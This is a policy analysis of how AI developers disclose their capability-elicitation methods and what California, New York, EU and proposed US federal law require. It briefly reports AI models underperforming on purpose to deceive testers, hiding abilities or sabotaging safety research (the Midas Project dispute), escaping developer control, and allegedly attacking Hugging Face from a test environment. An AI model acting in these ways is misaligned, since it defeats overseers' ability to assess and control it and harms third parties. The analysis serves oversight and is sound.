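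OpenAI's entry for the hacking challenges shows how useful a precise scoring rule can be. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, which normally means the chance that at least one of 12 tries succeeds. If the model solved a challenge in only one of the 16 runs, a random selection of 12 runs would have a 75% chance of including that success, so the model would score 75% on that challenge. It would score about 6% if OpenAI had scored single tries. A low score under such a generous rule would be good evidence that the model lacked the skill, at least with those tools and prompts. But GPT-5.5 did so well that the challenges could no longer measure its limits.

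The entry for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, is less clear. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's scoring as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 with ten trials in another. If Opus 4.7 solved a challenge once in ten tries, it would get full credit under the first rule and a tenth of the credit under the second. The institute gives the score as 96% at pass@1, which is so close to the maximum that the discrepancy matters little. If the score had been 30%, the discrepancy could have changed a reader's view of the model.

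Anthropic also disclosed that it ran its cyber tests with extended thinking off and effort at the default level, which gives outsiders a specific reason to ask whether higher settings would have raised the scores. The question matters more for a test of breaking into the Firefox browser than for Cybench, where scores are already near the maximum. Opus 4.7 did much worse on the Firefox test than Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model.

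More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on Google's cyber tests with Deep Think than without it. Testing only with Deep Think, which sounds like the stronger setting, would have understated the model's hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists only Deep Think for biology, so readers can't tell from it whether Deep Think also lowered the model's performance there.

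Most of the other details for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3.1 Pro report describes only Deep Think and refers readers to the earlier report for more on the evaluations. This saves repetition, but readers have to assume that Google DeepMind used the same scaffolds and prompts for both models. STREAM requires the information to be in the model report itself.

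The Future of Life Institute's elicitation indicator covers fine-tuning and prompt design too. Its summaries mention versions of models that refuse less, but no fine-tuning by these three companies to make a model better at the tested task. On prompt design, they describe little beyond Google DeepMind's use of questions over several turns. The only token limits they give for the three models are the 50 million and 100 million used in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5. The summaries also don't mention staff hours, but the indicator doesn't cover them, so this is only weak evidence that the companies didn't report them.

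Meta gave some of the most useful information in the index. For its Muse Spark model, it reported Cybench scores at pass@1 through pass@30, so readers can see whether extra tries were still raising the score when testing stopped. It also let the model submit up to 100 answers per challenge. Meta ran sensitive biology tests on isolated computers without outside tools. It made this weakness clear and presented the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

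xAI disclosed only that it had tested versions of Grok 4.1 without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation methods from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Its expert reviewers gave one grade for risk assessment as a whole, with elicitation as one of six indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+.

A company may get a poor grade because it tested badly, or because it tested well but published little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell which from public information, and it can't independently check what companies claim.

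### Test results across the industry

The *Evaluation Cards* audit of June 2026 checked for much less information but covered far more results, about 102,000 published for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, it looked for two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. For agentic tests, it also looked for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

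The results fall into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark or part of one, and a scoring metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic fields, 95.6% lacked the maximum output length, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. No agentic result came with an evaluation plan or limits.

If a developer doesn't publish the output limit, a reader can't rule out that the software cut off the model's longer answers. But publishing both basic fields wouldn't reveal much about how hard the developer tried to elicit capabilities, since the fields cover neither prompt design nor any fine-tuning.

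*Evaluation Cards* compares how fully developers and third parties documented their results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. On average, the developers' results contained 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for the third parties' results. The comparison is fair in that both sides tested the same models on the same benchmarks, but it covers a tiny part of the database.

An average of zero may also reflect how the data were collected. Some results come from the logs of standard testing software, which can include the settings. Others come from leaderboards and volunteers, and someone who copies a score from a company's table may leave out a setting that appears elsewhere in the document. The audit is therefore better evidence of what readers can find alongside a score than of what developers have disclosed anywhere.

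The figure on the project's live website was lower in autumn 2026, when 78% of the 134,652 combinations covered by *Evaluation Cards* lacked at least one item. The items most often missing were output length (77%) and the settings that control how the model picks its words (76%).

The drop from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that developers became more open. In June, fewer than 1,800 combinations had every field, while the later figures imply almost 30,000. Most of that increase could have come from well-documented results that the project added between the two dates, or from changes in what it counts. Only 8% of the results on the later site came from developers.

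Missing settings are more of a problem because independent testers rarely check each other's scores. In the June audit, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. *Evaluation Cards* reports 181 cases in which scores from different organisations could be compared on the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for random variation between runs, but without the settings a reader has no good way to tell which ones are.

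## What do California and New York require developers to disclose about testing?

California and New York both require large developers to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risks. Neither state requires them to report the prompts, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the inference compute or the fine-tuning recipe. A developer that leaves its prompts or output limits out of a model report is therefore probably not breaking California law, and New York's law won't change that when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have made developers keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat their tests, but the governor signed a replacement in March 2026 without that requirement.

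### Who has to report in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a tougher bill, SB 1047, that failed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build in an emergency shutdown, and would have made their legal liability for harm clearer. One draft would also have required a state division to review developers' annual certification reports and publish summaries of its findings, according to the bill database LegiPlex.

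Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He then convened a working group to draft a different policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter and more flexible framework, whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

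The act took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

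Only large developers have to publish anything about their tests. A smaller company with an equally powerful model need only publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

The tests are for catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model has to provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

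### What large developers must publish about tests

A large developer must publish two documents. One is a framework that applies to all its frontier models and describes how it approaches ten topics, including safeguards, security, outside evaluators, incidents and the risks of using models internally. The topic closest to elicitation is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Another topic is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, so it would have to address elicitation standards if the industry agreed on some. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

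The other document is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, due by the day of release. The developer can include it in an ordinary model report. A large developer's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took to follow its framework.

The act doesn't mention prompts, scaffolds or attempts. It uses computing power and fine-tuning to define a frontier model, which helps determine whether the law applies, but doesn't list them among the things developers must report. The word "elicit" occurs only in an exception for evaluations designed to bring out deceptive behaviour, so deception provoked by the developer's own test doesn't count as a safety incident.

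Because the act ties reports to model releases, a developer might also have no duty to publish new test results when it releases a much stronger scaffold for an old model. A better scaffold can make a model more capable without changing the model itself, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The act requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and has developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts.

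### Would a bare summary comply?

A large developer could probably cover all four required items in a few sentences. It could write that it tested a model for loss of control and for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, as its framework required, and that the model stayed below every threshold. It could add that an outside evaluator ran two of the cyber tests and that senior staff reviewed the results before release. Readers would still not know whether the testers gave the model one attempt per task or a hundred.

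The act arguably requires more. In its opening findings, the legislature says that not all developers report enough to protect the public, and it calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting." The act must also be construed liberally to achieve its purposes. A court could conclude that a summary with too little detail to inform anyone defeats those purposes.

But under the act, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to make these disclosures consistent with industry best practices. If best practice is optional, a court would struggle to interpret "summaries" as requiring something like STREAM's full-credit level. The details that some developers already publish, such as Anthropic's statement that it ran cyber tests with extended thinking off, therefore seem to go beyond what California requires.

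SB 53 requires developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a developer can use its framework to bind itself to more than the law otherwise requires. If it commits there to testing a version of the model without refusal training, skipping those tests is a violation. But developers write their own frameworks and can keep their commitments vague, which makes them easier to meet.

The ban on false statements provides some protection against overclaiming. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. If two people spent three days on a test with a broken search tool, claiming that they had found the model's maximum capability would be risky, but publishing the low score without describing the circumstances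 would be much safer. The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, and a developer could easily believe in good faith that a weak test was adequate.

### What goes to the state, and what stays with the developer

California also has a regulator-only tier of disclosure, in which information goes to a public authority but not to the public. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to these filings.

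This channel covers models a company uses before releasing them, which the public transparency reports miss. But it also requires only summaries, and it doesn't cover the full tests behind a public release. In early 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers.

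Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Each report must include a date, why the incident qualifies and a short description. These reports do not cover ordinary tests that went well.

A developer may redact documents it publishes under the act as needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

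The retention rule applies only to information that the developer redacted from a published document, so it does not ensure that a record of the testing is kept. A developer that never put its prompts in the report has nothing to redact, explain or keep. One that includes a full account of its scaffold and then redacts it has more obligations than one that leaves the scaffold out. SB 53 also gives no official a right to see the unredacted version on request, so the attorney general would need other investigative powers to get it.

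Employees are another possible source, because the act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. This would protect an evaluator who reported that a developer had described tests nobody had run. Outside contractors who do the same work are not covered, although they were in an earlier draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

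### Penalties and the first dispute

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it can apply to, though penalties for several violations could add up. The penalty section doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, even though some of the duties apply to them.

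*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an early public accusation under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that this classification required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

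OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk accompanied long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in what OpenAI called proxy evaluations, and the company's internal experts agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

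The dispute is mainly about what OpenAI promised, but OpenAI's defence depends on a low test result, the kind that needs the most evidence that testers tried hard to elicit the ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the ability, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Under SB 53, the group had no right to know which scaffold OpenAI used, how long it let the model run or how many attempts it allowed. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's demands as little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

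The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel rejected OpenAI's claim that SB 53 was ambiguous, had helped sponsor the law, so it was not a neutral reader of it.

Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different matter. He alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that the models attacked another company, Hugging Face, from that environment in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)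 doesn't mention SB 53.

Before filing the suit, Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. The office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI responded with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites CyberScoop. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed reports. If the allegation is right, a state may struggle to learn what happened in a developer's tests even with its strongest investigative tools.

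### New York's first version required records of tests

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). It required each company to write a safety and security protocol that would "describe in detail the testing procedure" for judging whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages.

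The procedure also had to evaluate whether that risk could increase if someone modified the model, ran it with more computing resources or combined it with other software. These changes correspond closely to fine-tuning, inference compute and scaffolds. The bill would have made developers explain how they tested for capabilities a determined user could add to the model, though it didn't use the word "elicitation". SB 53 has no similar requirement.

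The bill let developers redact trade secrets from the public copy of the protocol. It defined these as information that has economic value because others don't generally know it and that its holder makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Scaffolds and recipes may or may not meet this definition, but the answer would have mattered less here because, on request, a developer had to show state officials the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

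A separate clause required a developer, before releasing a model, to record information on the specific tests and results it used in its assessment, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure." The developer had to keep the record for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, also lists this record-keeping among the duties developers would have had before release.

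A record probably could not meet this standard without most of the items that SB 53 lets a developer omit. Someone repeating a test needs the exact model version, prompts, scaffold, token limit and scoring rule. If the testers fine-tuned the model, that person would also need the fine-tuning data and settings, or a copy of the resulting model. Someone trying to reproduce Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score without the harness, for instance, could do everything else correctly and still score far lower.

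The clause required developers to make the record only "as and when reasonably possible," and they didn't have to publish it or send it to anyone. The state had an express right of access to the protocol but not to the test records. Even a perfect record would not have shown that the testing was thorough, because it could omit staff hours and abandoned prompts, which aren't needed to repeat a test.

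Still, the records would have existed when an investigator looked for them. Unlike a summary, a record would have let an auditor who obtained it repeat the developer's test, replace the scaffold with a better one and measure how far the score rose, which would have given a minimum figure for the elicitation gap.

New York's bill also carried much heavier penalties than California's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It prohibited false statements and knowing omissions that were materially misleading, and it barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, judged California's requirements to be more prescriptive in its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (October 2025). That is fair for the laws as a whole, since SB 53 added transparency reports and whistleblower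 protections, but New York required far more on test records.

### The replacement dropped them

The replacement repeals all of the first version's main text and substitutes text that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The print in New York State Senate (2026) has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same ten framework topics and the same four summaries for large developers. It drops the duty to record tests in replicable detail, the state's right to see the unredacted protocol, the wording about modification and extra computing resources, and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The replacement also moved the start date to 1 January 2027, so no developer should ever have to keep those test records.

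In New York, a large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while in California it must describe only how it "approaches" them. A regulator could use New York's wording to demand a fuller account of how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities. But this requirement applies to the framework, which covers every model the company makes, and the report on any particular model can still consist of summaries. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, and the state has to agree to any change in the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries.

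| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 version | RAISE Act, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public account of testing | Summaries of assessments and results for each model | Testing procedure in detail, with redactions | Summaries of assessments and results for each model |
| Records that let others repeat tests | Not required | Required for as long as the model is in use, plus five years | Not required |
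| State access to unredacted documents on request | None | Safety protocol only | None |
| State power to add to reporting duties | None | None | Office may consider additional requirements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The new office could ask for more

The replacement creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay its costs. These developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it at least every two years. The contents listed in the law are mostly names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the statement must contain "all the information required by the office."

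The office's rulemaking power is more promising. The office can adopt regulations to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that doing so will promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after a critical incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. The list is expressly open-ended, so the office has a reasonable basis for requiring large developers to report attempt counts, scaffolds and token limits, either publicly or in confidence.

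Developers would have grounds to resist. "May consider" is weaker than "may impose", and none of the examples concerns the methods behind a test. The legislature also replaced a bill that required records good enough to repeat a whole test with one that didn't, and a developer could argue that the office should not restore by regulation what lawmakers had removed. The office could reply that a short list of settings is much less demanding than such a record. The section sets no deadline for any rules.

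California officials have no comparable power. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that accept equivalent federal incident reporting, and the Department of Technology recommends each year which models and developers the law should cover. Neither can require attempt counts in the transparency report, so California would need a new law to do that.

### What auditors may see

Legislators in both states considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A New York draft that the State Senate printed before the June 2025 version went further. It would have given an independent auditor access to unredacted materials as necessary every year and required the lead auditor to sign the report to certify its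 results. The developer would then have published a redacted version. Such a report comes close to an attestation, a signed statement in which an outside body confirms that it saw withheld details and gives its conclusions. However, the audit would have checked compliance with the law, including whether replicable test records existed, rather than whether testers had tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

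Newer state laws do more to establish who can audit AI developers than what auditors can see. California's SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters describes Illinois's law, SB 315, as similar to California's SB 53. Registration doesn't by itself entitle an auditor to see a developer's prompts or fine-tuning data, and California's advisers evidently thought such access needed further legislation.

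Those advisers reported in November 2026, after Newsom had ordered a review of the state's safety rules. They proposed that licensed verification organisations have sufficient access to models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. This would be a large change from a system based on summaries. Regulators might still not learn the methods, because an auditor's unredacted findings could contain no more about the scaffold than the developer's own report does.

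The advisers also suggested that the state, instead of the developer, might assign auditors to evaluations. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes METR staff member Rif Saurous, who told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to keep getting work. An auditor in that position may hesitate to ask for another month of testing or access to a better version of the model. The proposals are not binding, and legislators can start turning them into bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

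## What do European rules and proposed US federal law require?

The European Union goes further than California or New York. Developers that sign its voluntary Code of Practice commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation and telling a regulator how they did it, although the public gets only a summary. The main US federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give auditors and officials more access than either state does, but it would not require developers to describe their elicitation. As introduced, it would also prevent states from requiring this.

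### The AI Act's documentation duties

The AI Act is binding law throughout the EU. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

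Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. A developer that tested a model with a broken search tool would find it hard to argue that it had met this standard. But the article doesn't mention prompts, attempts or scaffolds, and it doesn't define the state of the art.

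Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers must keep. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, metrics and method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing, adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

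A developer could read this list narrowly. "Fine-tuning" might mean only the training that shaped the released product, which would leave out a version that testers trained for a biology test. The software components might be only those of the product, which would leave out the test scaffold. The broader reading makes more sense, because nobody can describe an evaluation strategy in detail without saying what resources the model had. Until the Commission or a court adopts that reading, a developer can plausibly describe its metrics at length without mentioning how many attempts it allowed.

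The documentation goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when the office requests it. The Act requires a public summary of a model's training content but no comparable summary of its tests.

Article 78 requires officials to protect the confidential business information and trade secrets they receive, including source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. The article doesn't let a developer refuse a request just because the answer contains a trade secret, but the developer could argue that the information isn't "strictly necessary".

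### What the Code of Practice says about elicitation

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

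Part of the safety chapter's appendix on model evaluations deals with elicitation. Signatories commit to minimising the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. The appendix suggests adjusting inference compute, scaffolds and tools, and using fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

It also requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation skills of the misusers relevant to the risk and the conditions in which people are likely to use the model, including its scaffolds and tools. If a developer's customers can turn on retained reasoning and compaction, as OpenAI's could, the developer can't rely on a test run without them.

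Signatories describe the risk scenarios themselves, which makes the standard for misuse less strict than it appears. A developer that assumes a novice attacker can meet the standard with much less work than one that assumes a well-funded team. The AI Office would have to challenge the developer's scenario before it could object to the testing.

### What the AI Office gets and what the public gets

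Signatories send the AI Office a model report when they release a model or, in some cases, shortly afterward. They may redact it only where national security law requires them to. The report must give all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how scores compare across model versions and test settings. It must also describe the evaluation teams' access and resources.

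If signatories answered fully, the AI Office would have most of what it needs to judge their effort. But unlike STREAM, the Code doesn't specify how much detail signatories must give about elicitation, so a signatory might argue that a paragraph about "prompt engineering and a standard agent scaffold" meets its commitment.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes vague descriptions easier to check. Five random samples would have about a 67% chance of including at least one spoiled run if a software fault spoiled 20% of the runs, but only about a 23% chance if it spoiled 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should if officials suspect a problem.

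The public gets far less, because signatories must publish a summarised version of the model report only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary only has to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, so a developer can leave out elicitation. The Code doesn't require a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed.

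### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand the documentation that Annex XI requires, along with any further information it needs to check compliance. This power applies to every developer of a general-purpose model, whether or not it signed the Code. The Commission could therefore ask Meta for attempt counts, token limits and prompts even though Meta has not promised to report them.

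The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating systemic risks. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. An evaluator with that access could measure part of the elicitation gap directly. Developers that break the rules, give misleading answers or refuse access face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

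The AI Act does not require the Commission to announce its requests for information, so a developer could hand over its whole elicitation record without outsiders learning of the request.

### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers publish

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

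The larger draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contained one promising idea for elicitation. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have catalogued the testing methods that industry and academia use, checked how well they work, and coordinated or developed others. This could have produced a shared standard for elicitation, even if only a voluntary one, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't include this provision.

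The bill sets three levels of duty for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations:

- Every such developer publishes a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model.
- A large developer also publishes a safety framework, complies with it and hires an outside auditor every year. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the past three years.
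- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, also hires a licensed verifier.

The transparency report must cover the same points about risk assessments that California's SB 53 requires in large developers' reports. Like SB 53, the bill doesn't mention prompts, attempts or scaffolds.

The bill improves on SB 53 in two ways. First, its definition of a substantial modification includes adding a new feature to a model, if the change calls for a new risk assessment, so a powerful new scaffold for an old model might trigger a new report. Second, a developer may not knowingly "convey a false impression" about anything the report must cover. This clause could apply to a developer that presented a low score as reassuring when it knew the testing was poor. But the government would have to prove that the developer knew, and the bill exempts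 reasonable statements made in good faith.

A developer that first releases a model under confidentiality agreements for security reasons could delay the public report, but would have to send it to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time of that release.

### Why an unredacted copy can still say nothing

Developers could redact public reports on much the same terms as in California, and also to protect risk-prevention mechanisms. The FRONTIER Act would add a requirement that developers send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

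That copy contains only what the developer wrote in the report. If one company writes three pages about its scaffold and fine-tuning recipe and then redacts them, the Under Secretary still receives all three pages. If a second company writes only that its model "remained below the threshold for biological risk", it has nothing to redact, and the Under Secretary learns no more about its testing than a reader of its website. As under SB 53, the second company also has fewer obligations, so a company worried about leaks would have good reason to follow its example.

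The Under Secretary could narrow this gap by regulation. Within 180 days of enactment, the bill would require minimum standards for safety frameworks, which must address how developers assess dangerous capabilities. These standards could require developers to commit in their frameworks to a written account of prompts, attempts and scaffolds for each test. The Under Secretary could also set "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, which might include a form with a box for each item. A developer would probably object that the power to set formats doesn't include the power to require new content. Listing these items in the bill itself would make the requirement much harder to dispute.

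### What auditors and licensed verifiers would see

A large developer's auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer could forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework. If the developer had promised strong elicitation in that framework, the auditor would need to see the test records. But if it had promised only to "evaluate models for biological risk," it could argue that the prompts were irrelevant.

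The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, but the bill is unclear about who would get the full version. One clause would give the Under Secretary and the attorney general a redacted copy on request, but the general rule on redactions seems to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacts before publishing.

Licensed verifiers offer a better way to examine elicitation. An independent verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards and risk monitoring were adequate, not just whether the company kept its promises. It could request unredacted records and would have to disclose any material limits on its access. At least every six months, it would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A senior official of the verifier would certify that the report was accurate and omitted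 nothing material, which would make it close to an attestation.

Officials could then request the unredacted report and its supporting materials. If a verifier had relied on the prompts and transcripts from a cyber test, officials could get them even if the developer's public report omitted them. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a finding.

Even so, the bill doesn't require verifiers to examine elicitation. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for their assessments and could include elicitation, but otherwise a verifier could spend most of its time on governance and security. Only developers in the very large tier would need a verifier, and that duty would begin no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with capacity for a client.

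The bill exempts what verifiers send the Under Secretary from federal public-records requests. It has no such clause for developers' unredacted transparency reports, which would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

### Would states still be able to ask for more?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, some state laws. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The disclosure area explicitly includes the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of tests.

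The term "methodologies" would cover elicitation, so the bill would stop states from requiring developers to disclose how they test, but it would not require that disclosure either. New York's new office could no longer use its rulemaking power to ask for attempt counts and token limits. Illinois's annual audits would also be at risk. They are due to begin in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

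*FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies." The principle is sensible, but for elicitation the bill's preemption matches those functions poorly.

The bill's effect on existing state laws is less certain, because "new" could mean obligations that states add after the bill passes, or any obligations that federal law doesn't already impose. Trahan's office has said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Saxena.

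The length of the preemption has caused some confusion. In the June draft, preemption of state laws on how developers build models would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, but the July bill sets no time limit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia still attacked a three-year limit in the federal bill, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His worry would be greater under the July text, since a state that discovered a problem with testing would have to wait for Congress to act.

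At the same debate, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that companies need a consistent national standard. He has a point, because filling out fifty slightly different forms for the same test would take time that staff could spend testing. A single federal list of the elicitation details to report would solve that problem, but the July bill would give companies uniformity without such a list.

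On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state duty to report attempt counts would have a good chance of surviving. A duty to publish scaffolds might lead to a lawsuit, because a developer could argue that publishing them helps attackers and makes the public less safe, so the law is not "more protective".

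### Where the federal proposals stand

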